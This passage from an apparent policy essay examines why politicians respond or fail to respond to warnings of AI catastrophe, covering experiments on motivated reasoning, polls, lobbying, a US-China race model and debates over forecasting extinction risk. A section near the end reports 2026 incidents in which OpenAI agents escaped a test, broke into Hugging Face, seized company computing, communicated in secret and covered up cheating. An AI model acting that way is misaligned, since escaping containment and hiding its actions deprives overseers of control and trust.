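Citizens who take a great interest in politics responded in the opposite way to politicians, and accounted for most of the improvement among citizens. This suggests that the politicians' response isn't fully explained by politics attracting people with strong opinions, because these citizens should then have responded as politicians did.

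The other explanation is that the job teaches politicians to defend their positions. Voters and opponents punish politicians for changing their minds, so politicians learn to treat a demand for reasons as an attack. The results fit this explanation better. Having to give reasons made no difference to councillors with only a year in office (39% of the sample), but it made those with five years or more considerably more biased. The experienced councillors also cited the satisfaction figures when they liked them, and more often turned to other arguments, such as fairness or staff training, when they did not.

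This comparison can't show for certain that the job causes the bias. Every experienced councillor had won re-election, so voters may have kept the stubborn ones and voted out those who admitted mistakes. Either way, the bias has a practical cause, since a councillor who misreads a table to avoid contradicting her campaign promises may be protecting her career.

This suggests that a politician's response to an AI warning depends on when and where he hears it. A senator who has called the danger a hoax on television and then has to explain himself at a public hearing is in the same position as the experienced councillors. A private conversation before he takes a position should work better, as ControlAI's briefings may have done with British MPs who had no position to defend.

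### Mayors who wanted the evidence

Hjort and colleagues' experiments in Brazil are much more encouraging. In one, 764 local officials, about half of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would raise test scores in their own municipality. They could then buy the results of a real study, paying with lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36. They paid more for large studies than for small ones, which makes sense because large studies are more precise.

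Officials who saw a result generally moved their estimates towards it, though about a quarter didn't change them at all. Hjort and colleagues found little sign that officials favoured results that confirmed their existing views or responded more to good news than to bad. The test was not precise enough to rule out a small bias.

The second experiment, on tax reminder letters, involved 1,818 mayors at a national convention. The researchers randomly invited about half of them to a 45-minute session about the letters, and 38% of those invited came, although they could have spent the time networking. The researchers checked 15 to 24 months later which municipalities were using the letters. Mayors who couldn't stand for re-election had responded about as much as the others, so they evidently did not need the prospect of votes to act on research.

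The Brazilian and Danish experiments differ in several ways that could explain their contrasting results. Hjort and colleagues chose their topics after asking 60 mayors what they wanted to know about. Few politicians have a stake in opposing reminder letters, whereas Danish councillors had been fighting over privatisation for years. The information in Brazil also came through a non-partisan confederation that over 80% of municipalities belong to. The mayors gained from being right, because a letter that works brings in money. Finally, the Brazilian experiment did not ask participants to interpret figures that clashed with their party's beliefs, so they had little opportunity to show the bias seen in Denmark.

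Comparing two countries can't show which of these differences matters most. The Danish experiments provide better evidence because they changed only the labels. Councillors' politics affected how they judged the figures when the suppliers were labelled public and private, but not when they were labelled A and B. This supports Yudkowsky's prediction and suggests that politicians may judge a warning about AI fairly as long as the subject doesn't divide them politically.

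### Has AI acquired sides?

Between 2019 and 2022, American state legislatures passed some of the first laws on AI, often with votes from both parties. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, examines how that agreement formed and why it started to break down. They surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and followed four laws through the legislatures of Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. Only about 2% of the legislators they contacted answered the survey, and Republicans were somewhat overrepresented.

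At that time the parties agreed that AI was a problem. Of the legislators, 65% thought it better to start regulating AI right away than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties, and 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. But they disagreed about what to do. Two-thirds of Democrats wanted formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred lighter oversight. The parties also disagreed when AI involved an issue that already divided them. On police use of AI, 51% of Democrats thought the risks outweighed the benefits, but only 18% of Republicans did. On self-driving cars, which had not divided the parties before, 28% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans thought so.

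Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can turn an AI bill into a partisan fight: how its supporters describe the problem, what remedy they propose, who speaks for and against it, and which existing policy area it falls into. An Idaho law on software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial is an example of the first. Its supporters began by talking about racial bias, which some legislators denied was a problem. They then dropped a requirement to show the software was unbiased and asked only that the public be able to inspect it, and the Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously.

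In Illinois, both parties backed a 2019 law that made employers tell applicants when AI would review their video interviews. Two years later, a number of Republicans voted against an amendment that required some employers to report applicants' race.

Two Colorado laws suggest that who testifies can affect whether legislators vote along party lines. In 2021, a bill on insurers' use of AI set ten insurance associations against twelve civil rights and consumer groups. No academics took part, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. A year later, six academics spoke or wrote in favour of a bill restricting facial recognition by police and schools, which won some Republican votes. Those Republicans may have been swayed by the bill's restricting the government rather than private business, and not by the academics.

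Jacobson and colleagues think that such agreement has become rarer since 2022. They cite the 2025 Paris summit as an example, where Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Their evidence is about discrimination and privacy, so it may not apply to catastrophe, but their four triggers help explain what happened in Congress in 2026. Human extinction has not traditionally been either party's issue, and it alarmed members of both. The remedies are more partisan. Trump's voluntary accord is the sort of oversight that Republicans in the survey preferred, while the three main bills, each of which would create a federal regulator, have only one Republican sponsor between them.

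Polls of voters from October 2026 show a similar pattern. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos ran a national poll, reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC ran another national poll, which the Los Angeles Times covered. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026) surveyed 1,000 likely voters in Georgia. The table lists some results, starting with the widest gap between the parties.

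| Share who said that | Poll | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI brings a high risk of greater economic inequality | ABC/Post/Ipsos | 66% | 36% |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC | about 75% | about 50% |
| Government should do more to regulate AI | Georgia | 82% | 61% |
| AI brings a high risk of human extinction | ABC/Post/Ipsos | 40% | 24% |
| AI brings a high risk that people will lose the ability to decide for themselves | ABC/Post/Ipsos | 68% | 55% |

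Democrats are more worried than Republicans on every question, but the gap over extinction (16 points) is about half the gap over inequality (30 points), which the parties argued about long before AI. Sixteen points is still a real difference. Trump's "hoax" remark in September may have widened it, or Republicans may have been less worried all along. A single poll taken after the remark can't show which explanation is right.

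Voters have not settled which party they trust more on AI. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, few people thought either party was better.

People are more divided over what to give up for safety than over whether AI is dangerous. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a Politico poll from September in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The same people were split over whether the country should slow down if that meant falling behind, and Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead of China and other countries. Someone can therefore take the danger seriously and still side with those who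 oppose slowing down. The Danish results suggest that she may then start to doubt the danger too.

Politicians can also talk about AI without dividing people. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from late 2024 with 11,418 Americans, Germans and Italians. Some read a statement by an invented politician about what AI and automation would do to the economy, and others read no statement. A pessimistic statement raised the share who wanted government to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The statements had the most effect on people who had started with the opposite view, so opinions moved closer together.

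This is roughly the opposite of what happened with the Danish councillors, most likely because the participants had no side to defend. Parties had said little about AI, and the politician was fictitious. However, Battiston and colleagues asked about jobs rather than catastrophe, and ran the experiment two years before presidents and senators started arguing about extinction.

### Asking who benefits

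A politician who asks whom a warning helps may be acting rationally. Alexander defended open debate by imagining a hospital owned by a drug company that punishes doctors for prescribing competitors' medicine. One of his critics pointed out that a patient there would be right to distrust the doctors, because an interested party controls what they say. The patient can't check the prescription herself, so the doctors' interests are among the best evidence she has.

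Bayes' rule shows how much difference this should make. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, then hears a warning about it. The figures below are invented.

| Speaker | Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance of a warning if it is not | Her estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from alarm | 90% | 80% | 11% |
| Gains and loses nothing | 90% | 20% | 33% |
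| Loses by warning | 50% | 5% | 53% |

The first speaker would probably give the warning whether or not the danger was real, so the legislator learns almost nothing from it. But her estimate still shouldn't fall below 10% unless the speaker is more likely to raise the alarm when there is no danger than when there is. A legislator who becomes surer that AI is safe because she dislikes the people warning about it has made a mistake, even if she is right about their motives. Another of Alexander's readers made the same point about the supervolcano, which may erupt even if the rich gleefully pay for the research and the public ignores it for that reason.

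Suspecting someone's motives also doesn't answer their argument. The critic who raised the hospital example quoted another writer, who thought Alexander might well be a shill for the elite. That writer said the first priority would still be to prove his claims wrong, because naming the people who paid him would persuade nobody if he turned out to be right. For example, a trade group for companies that insure bail helped to write Idaho's law, because software that let more defendants go free would have cost them business. Their motive was obvious, but it was still true that the public could not see how the software worked.

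The Danish councillors could check the figures themselves, so they had no need to ask who benefited. Legislators can check only some claims about AI. They can confirm that an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, regardless of which party finds the fact useful, because both companies have said so. But they can't confirm anyone's estimate of the odds of extinction, so they have good reason to consider what each speaker stands to gain, including those who say not to worry.

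## Would politicians free of these biases act differently?

A senator might make none of the mistakes described so far and still vote against a bill that she thinks would halve the chance of human extinction from AI, which she puts at 1%. She might judge probabilities well, understand how AI works and not care which party a warning helps.

Her vote changes the outcome only if the bill passes or fails by a single vote. Suppose the chance of that is one in 100. Voting yes then lowers the chance of extinction by 0.5% × 1/100, or one in 20,000. If a yes vote also adds 2 percentage points to her chance of losing her seat, the vote is 400 times as likely to end her career in office as to save her life. A politician who cared only about herself would vote no unless she thought dying was more than 400 times as bad as losing an election.

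The same calculation favours the bill if she cares about other people, because a one-in-20,000 chance of saving eight billion lives saves 400,000 lives in expectation. Few people would openly choose a Senate seat over that many lives. So incentives explain her inaction only if she puts her career far above strangers' lives, doubts that the bill would work, or believes she can do more good by staying in office. Politicians can easily persuade themselves of the last of these.

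### What voters reward

The best-known evidence that voters give politicians little reason to prevent disasters comes from natural disasters in the United States. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, studied about 3,100 counties across the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They tested whether the president's party did better where the federal government had spent more on disaster relief, or more on disaster preparation, after allowing for national swings and each county's usual vote.

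Relief won votes. If the government raised relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party could expect to gain

0.454 × ln((10 + 1) ÷ (1 + 1)) = 0.77 percentage points

where ln is the natural logarithm, which makes each extra dollar count for less than the one before. That works out at about $27,000 of relief for each additional vote. Spending on preparedness won no detectable votes at all.

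Presidents spent accordingly. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one election cycle and $15 in the long run. With sampling error, the $7 figure could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13, but even the lowest figure is a good return.

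The paper's tests suggest an explanation other than the short-sightedness in its title. Voters ignored preparedness projects even when the government started and finished them within one presidential term. They also ignored relief that went to the community, such as money for clearing debris, and rewarded only payments to individuals. Voters may simply notice a cheque more than a flood channel, and a law on AI testing would not pay them anything.

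Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters do care about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also said how likely they were to re-elect imaginary governors. Raising spending on prevention helped a governor 3.3 times as much as raising spending on relief, even though respondents read that he had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it. Voters also approved nine of 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness that legislatures put to them between 1990 and 2022.

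Both findings can be true. The survey told people what the governor had done, while real voters seldom hear about a flood that did little damage. But Gilens and colleagues also cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. Better judgement would change what politicians do if they neglect prevention for that reason. Short has said that officials should feel "emboldened" to spend more on prevention, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026).

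### Benefits nobody sees

Voters can have good reasons not to reward prevention. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which voters know that politicians spend too little on prevention, yet would punish one who spent more. Voters in the model can't tell whether a politician spends heavily because the danger is real or because he benefits from the contracts, so heavy spending looks suspicious. A voter could likewise wonder whether a senator wants compulsory AI audits to improve safety or to help an auditing firm in her state.

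An experiment in Malawi, where floods come almost every year, supports part of this account. In Hartmann's (2023) *Do Voters Prefer Relief over Preparedness?*, rural voters chose between hypothetical parliamentary candidates with different records on floods. They gave more credit for relief efforts than for preparedness efforts, but when they learned that the preparations had worked, they valued them about as much as effective relief. They also seemed to reward preparation more after seeing it succeed several times. Hartmann found no sign that suspicion of corruption explained their doubts about preparedness, so they may have expected the preparations to fail.

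Voters will find it much harder to see whether an AI law works. After a storm, people in Malawi can look at a drainage channel and a dry field. If an audit in 2029 stops a company from releasing a system that would have escaped its control, nobody will know what would have happened. The law's economic costs would be visible well before that audit, since companies can point to delayed products and a senator's opponent can name the jobs that went elsewhere. A senator who supported the law might therefore lose votes even if it prevented human extinction.

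### The race with China as a game

Neither the United States nor China can remove the danger alone, because the other could still build the dangerous system. In the simplest version of this problem, each country either restrains its AI developers or lets them race. The numbers are invented. A country that races while the other holds back gains 4 points of advantage, and its rival loses 4. Each loses 100 points in a catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe is zero if both hold back, 2% if one races and 4% if both race. The table gives the American score first.

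| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 0, 0 | −6, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, −6 | −4, −4 |

A country that races alone scores 4 − (2% × 100) = 2. The United States scores higher by racing, whatever China does. It gets 2 instead of 0 if China holds back, and −4 instead of −6 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both countries race and score −4, although both would have scored 0 by holding back. Both governments reach this result, known as a prisoner's dilemma, without misjudging anything.

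However, the result depends heavily on how much risk racing adds. Racing is the better choice only when its 4-point advantage exceeds 100 times the added probability of catastrophe, so a country should stop if racing would raise that probability by more than 4 percentage points.

| Risk if one races | Risk if both race | Best choice if the rival restrains | Best choice if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
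| 2% | 4% | Race | Race |
| 6% | 8% | Restrain | Race |
| 6% | 12% | Restrain | Restrain |

If the risk of catastrophe is 2% when one country races and 4% when both do, a promise to hold back is worthless unless each country can check that the other is keeping it and respond if it isn't. If the risks are 6% and 8%, a single racer creates most of the danger, so each country would hold back if it trusted the other to do the same, and talks could be enough. If the risks are 6% and 12%, a country should hold back even if its rival won't.

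Speaker Mike Johnson says that emergency regulation would lose the race with China. He may be right about the incentives, but his argument works only if racing adds little risk compared with what the country would lose by falling behind. A government that values the advantage more will accept more risk to keep it, perhaps 20 percentage points instead of 4. Suppose a government that would accept 4 points believes racing raises the risk of catastrophe from 2% to 4%, when it really raises it from 6% to 12%. That government will race by mistake. Misjudging probabilities can therefore create what looks like a pure problem of incentives.

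Real governments also have more than two options. Requiring a company to test a model for a few weeks gives up much less than 4 points, so it makes sense at a much lower level of risk than a complete halt would.

### Lobbying and campaign money

AI companies have been spending more to influence Congress. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight, put federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million for July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. The companies' filings add up to only $5.79 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), which attributes the difference to accounting methods. Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any big technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk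 antitrust* (2026).

The money from the two main AI campaign networks is not all against regulation, although the head of a safety non-profit told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The table uses figures from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
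|---|---|---|
| Wants | Stricter AI rules | Light federal rules |
| Backers include | Dario Amodei of Anthropic | The investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman |
| Spending on the 2026 midterms | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates who won | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48 |

Leading the Future's better record is weak evidence of the power of money, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Wealthy individuals gave far more than either network. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million, mainly to Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), and the Republicans lost both chambers. But nobody knows how the same candidates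 would have done without the money.

A single race may have influenced politicians more than the spending totals. Alex Bores, who wrote New York State's AI safety law, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Since his side spent nearly twice as much, money alone can't explain the result. A state legislator considering a similar law may still conclude that writing it would lead to an $8 million campaign against her.

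The attack also hurt the industry. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation, and Sledge suggests that the race drove AI groups out of public view. Campaign spending also does not guarantee loyalty. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that its funders oppose.

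Money is probably more effective at blocking laws than at passing them. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats are certain of only 56 seats from January. Opponents of AI rules can therefore win by keeping a handful of senators on their side, while supporters have to win over both chambers and the president.

### Time and committees

Members of Congress have introduced at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, according to a count cited by POGO. Few of these bills can get a hearing. Responsibility for AI is also split among the committees for national security, jobs, energy and consumer protection, which rarely act together, as The Straits Times points out.

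A well-calibrated member of the agriculture committee might reasonably decide to leave AI to others. She can co-sponsor a bill but can't schedule a hearing on it, and an hour on farm safety might save more lives than an hour on a bill that never reaches a vote. This reasoning is sound for each member, but if everyone followed it, no one would work on AI. It also doesn't excuse the leaders and committee chairs who decide what Congress spends its time on.

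### Popular rules that win few votes

Polls show strong support for AI safety rules, so voter opposition doesn't explain why politicians haven't passed them. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026. It found that 84%, including 82% of Republicans, agreed that the risk of losing control of AI is serious and that Congress should make sure it is addressed. Given a choice between mandatory safety standards and no regulation, 78% chose the standards and 8% chose no regulation. For the most capable models, 65% preferred required government review and 22% preferred voluntary review.

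These figures probably overstate how firm the support is. The respondents came from online panels that people choose to join, and they could agree that Congress should address a serious risk without giving anything up. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the wording, though even the lowest figure is a clear majority.

Public support has produced little law partly because few people base their vote on the issue. After the midterms, the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). This is consistent with the exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, because a voter can have several major factors and still decide on the price of food. If 84% of voters want Congress to act but only 1% base their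 vote on the issue, a senator who does nothing loses at most 1% of the vote.

Extinction risk may be an especially weak reason to vote for someone. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best. People might respond differently since the alarm of September 2026, which came after the test. That November, Senator Jon Ossoff mentioned extinction in his victory speech.

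Voters have acted against data centres. The side opposing development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests in November, in both Republican and Democratic areas. Data centres are easy to vote against because they are visible and can raise electricity bills. Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, became more sceptical of them as the election approached. Andrew Mamo, a Democratic adviser quoted by Mills, thinks the governors were responding to public resistance, though he had not seen their private polling.

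### Telling incentives from bias

If bias is what stops politicians from acting, better judgement should change their votes even when the rewards stay the same. If the obstacle is incentives, they should vote differently once the rewards change, even without changing their beliefs.

The two governors fit the incentive explanation, since nobody had trained them in probability. So do the congressional staff who seemed worried about extinction in 2023 but didn't plan to work on it, and the security practitioners who put the risk of catastrophe above their own limit while their institutions did little. Some evidence from Britain points the other way. Members of the House of Lords never face an election, so if fear of voters were the main obstacle, peers should be much readier than MPs to support ControlAI's campaign. But the campaign briefed similar numbers of each in its first months, and similar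 numbers have signed its statement. Signing is unlikely to lose an MP many votes, though, so peers and MPs might differ more over a law that would.

Jacob Coxon's resignation changed what members of Congress knew and what their voters were talking about in the same week, so we can't tell from the response whether new information or voter pressure caused it. Retiring members would be a better test. If they support AI rules much more often than similar colleagues seeking re-election, electoral incentives are probably holding the others back. The Brazilian mayors who couldn't stand again used research about as much as those who could, but that research was about tax reminder letters, which posed no electoral risk, so the result may not apply to AI rules.

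Incentives can also affect beliefs. A senator whose donors oppose AI rules could admit to herself that there is a 2% chance of catastrophe and vote against the rules anyway, but she may find it more comfortable to decide the chance is 0.1%. She would then be sincere in saying she was not worried. The Danish experiments suggest how this might happen, since having to justify an answer made long-serving councillors more biased but had no such effect on newcomers. A briefing might not persuade her much, because she has a reason to look for faults in it. Changing what she stands to lose might make her more willing to listen.

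The same pressure can push politicians towards alarm. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters more than pro-AI spending, according to NDTV Profit. A Democrat who has just won by attacking technology companies has a motive to believe the worst about their products. Researchers could look for both effects by privately asking legislators to estimate the danger, then asking again after they announce their retirement. If the estimates changed without new evidence about AI, the job had probably influenced the earlier ones.

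## Is doubt about AI catastrophe a bias at all?

Suppose a senator understands AI, has no donors or voters to please on the subject, and still puts the chance that it will cause human extinction at one in a million. Anyone who calls her biased is assuming that the true chance is higher. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think nobody can show that it is. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that governments should not base decisions on any published estimate, high or low.

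### Three ways to support a number

Narayanan and Kapoor describe three ways a forecaster could try to convince a sceptic and argue that all three fail for extinction by AI.

Inductive estimates rely on past events. An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, who form what statisticians call a reference class. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI. None of these shows whether anyone can build a superintelligence or whether they would lose control of it.

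Deductive estimates rely on a trusted theory of how something works. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of impacts larger than anyone has seen. Data from nuclear tests helps them calculate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how governments will respond.

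That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". Prominent researchers' estimates run from effectively zero to 99%, as Field notes. In a late-2022 tournament, AI experts and people with strong forecasting records spent months trying to persuade each other about the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The table shows the range of their answers.

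| | A quarter gave this or less | Median | A quarter gave this or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Skilled forecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Few of them changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others. Their written reasons contained no quantitative models of how powerful AI would lead to disaster. One idea was that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster, accidentally wiping out humanity.

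Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that politicians know what to do with such numbers. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor thought an optimist's estimate should be about a thousand times lower.

### Why a good record is not enough

A forecaster might ask people to trust her because she has been right before. The trouble is that tournament scores barely punish someone who exaggerates rare dangers. Take the Brier score, the squared-distance score from Mellers and Tetlock's tournaments, where lower is better. Suppose an event has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, and a forecaster gives it 1%, which is 10,000 times too high. When it doesn't happen, she scores

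0.01² = 0.0001

while a rival who gave the correct chance scores almost exactly zero. If she instead gave 60% to an event with a 50% chance, the mistake would cost her 0.1², or 0.01, on average. That is a hundred times the penalty for a much smaller exaggeration. She could overstate every rare danger and still beat her rival by being slightly better at predicting elections.

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true chance of every event, but one of them never gives a figure below 1%. They calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% confident that the better forecaster would have the better Brier score.

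The number is that high partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck outweighs the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, about 80,000 would be enough. Someone who looked only at rare events would need far fewer. If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, her figure was probably too high, because if it were right, there would have been a 95% chance of at least one happening. So a tester could identify someone who habitually exaggerates risks in a subject with plenty of rare events. But skill at judging the risk of coups or bridge collapses may not carry over to judging the risk of extinction by AI.

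Some forecasting tournaments use a logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to an event that then happens. Narayanan and Kapoor think this encourages unsure forecasters to choose the high end of their range, but doing so need not be a mistake. Someone who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1% or 0.01% should report the average, about 0.5%, which is also the right figure for calculating expected loss.

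### Acting without a reliable number

Governments and engineers often have to act on dangers that nobody has measured. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while the agency's engineers guessed about one in 100. Neither group had data from large trials. Two of the shuttles' 135 missions ended in disaster, so the engineers were much closer.

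However, those engineers knew the machine they were judging, while nobody has yet built a superintelligence. Yudkowsky also notes in his 2008 chapter that the *Challenger* disaster looks easier to prevent in hindsight than it was. To prevent it, NASA would have had to deal with every warning that seemed as serious as the one about the faulty seals.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that nuclear war also lacks a good reference class. Only one war has involved nuclear weapons. The reply also defends numerical forecasts as a way to track a changing danger. Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, and Russia invaded on 24 February. This example supports numerical forecasts in general more than it supports them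 for AI, since forecasters had many earlier invasions to learn from.

A government that refuses to estimate a danger still has to decide what to do about it, and its decision implies an estimate. Suppose, using invented figures, that a measure would cut the chance of extinction by a tenth and that a government would spend $10 million to save a life.

| Chance of extinction | Expected lives saved | Most the measure is worth |
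|---|---|---|
| 3% | 24 million | $240 trillion |
| 0.38% | 3 million | $30 trillion |
| 0.01% | 80,000 | $800 billion |
| One in a million | 800 | $8 billion |

If the government rejects the measure at a price of $1 billion, it is acting as if the chance were below one in eight million. The table also shows how a government could choose a policy without deciding what the odds are. A $1 billion programme of audits that had this effect would be worthwhile in every row. A $5 trillion halt to AI development that reduced the risk by the same amount would be worthwhile only in the first two.

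The top row also shows why such calculations trouble Narayanan and Kapoor. $240 trillion is more than the world produces in a year, so a guessed probability of a few per cent could justify almost any restriction. No one has measured how much audits would reduce the danger, either.

Uncertainty also counts against very low estimates. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg point out that a risk estimate holds only if the argument behind it is correct. Suppose the senator admits a 5% chance that her reasoning is wrong, in which case she would put the danger at 1%. Her overall estimate should then be

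0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005

or one in 2,000, which is 500 times her original figure. By the same reasoning, a researcher who is 99% sure of extinction should lower his estimate.

Much of the disagreement is about who has to prove their case. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden on people who want to restrict others, because a government should be able to justify its rules to reasonable people who disagree. Price puts it on people who dismiss the danger, because a mistake could kill everyone. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas, who contrasts criminal courts, which let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent, with emergency rooms, which treat many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack. A senator could take either approach to AI rules without misjudging any probability.

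A weakness of Price's position is that if tiny risks of huge disasters always count, they could rule out nearly everything. He answers that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny, but Narayanan and Kapoor reject those figures.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor recommend

Neither of them wants governments to ignore AI. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan included existential threats among the "valid things to worry about", though he expects AI to change the world over decades. They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk of extinction is negligible, and to respond faster to new evidence.

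They give more detail in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published in May 2026. They prefer resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, to stopping dangerous models from spreading. A government could help hospitals, schools and power grids find weaknesses in their software, and could screen orders for synthetic DNA. These steps would help defend against an attack no matter who was behind it.

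They see strict controls as costly and brittle. Governments could limit nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to obtain, and even that took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and they estimate that freely available models are only months behind the best ones. They object less to voluntary testing before release, which could give defenders time to prepare.

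Their recommendations would work best against people who misuse AI. Protecting a hospital's computers would do less against a superintelligence that could find another way in. The non-profit AI Futures Project argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, after which calculations of its limits will no longer hold. If that's right, resilience may not be enough.

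Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. One of their readers objected that people who say nobody can estimate the risk can't be very confident that a policy would raise it.

The two sides still agree on some policies. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very rapidly. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 essay, both camps support transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety research, but the federal government had taken no concrete action on any of them.

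### What the incidents of 2026 changed

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor could say there was little evidence to change anyone's mind about extinction. Then OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that such evidence had changed his view. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Amodei saw little sense in slowing development in 2023, when models could not act coherently by themselves or carry out serious deception. According to Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell called the incident a "significant loss of control" because the agents had also taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing systems.

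Sceptics put the OpenAI agents' behaviour down to human error. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, warn that words like "rogue" draw attention away from how OpenAI's managers designed the test. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) calls it a "normal accident", the kind of failure that complicated systems tend to produce. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in Breakthrough Journal, finds little sign that the agents had a will of their own, though it notes that they communicated in secret, broke instructions and covered up cheating.

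Poor management doesn't make the danger less real, since the same managers may be in charge of a more capable system next year. The warnings also never depended on machines having a will. Still, the incident is much better evidence about losing control than about extinction. Astronomers can extrapolate from small impacts to large ones because they know how size and frequency are related. AI researchers now have a few small escapes to study but don't know how the size of escapes relates to their frequency, so they can't calculate how often one would be too large to contain.

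### Biases among those who warn

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and then work among others who agree. In AI safety circles, they argue, giving a high chance of doom has become a way to show commitment. Many forecasters also belong to the effective altruism movement, which tries to do as much good as possible and has long worried about extinction.

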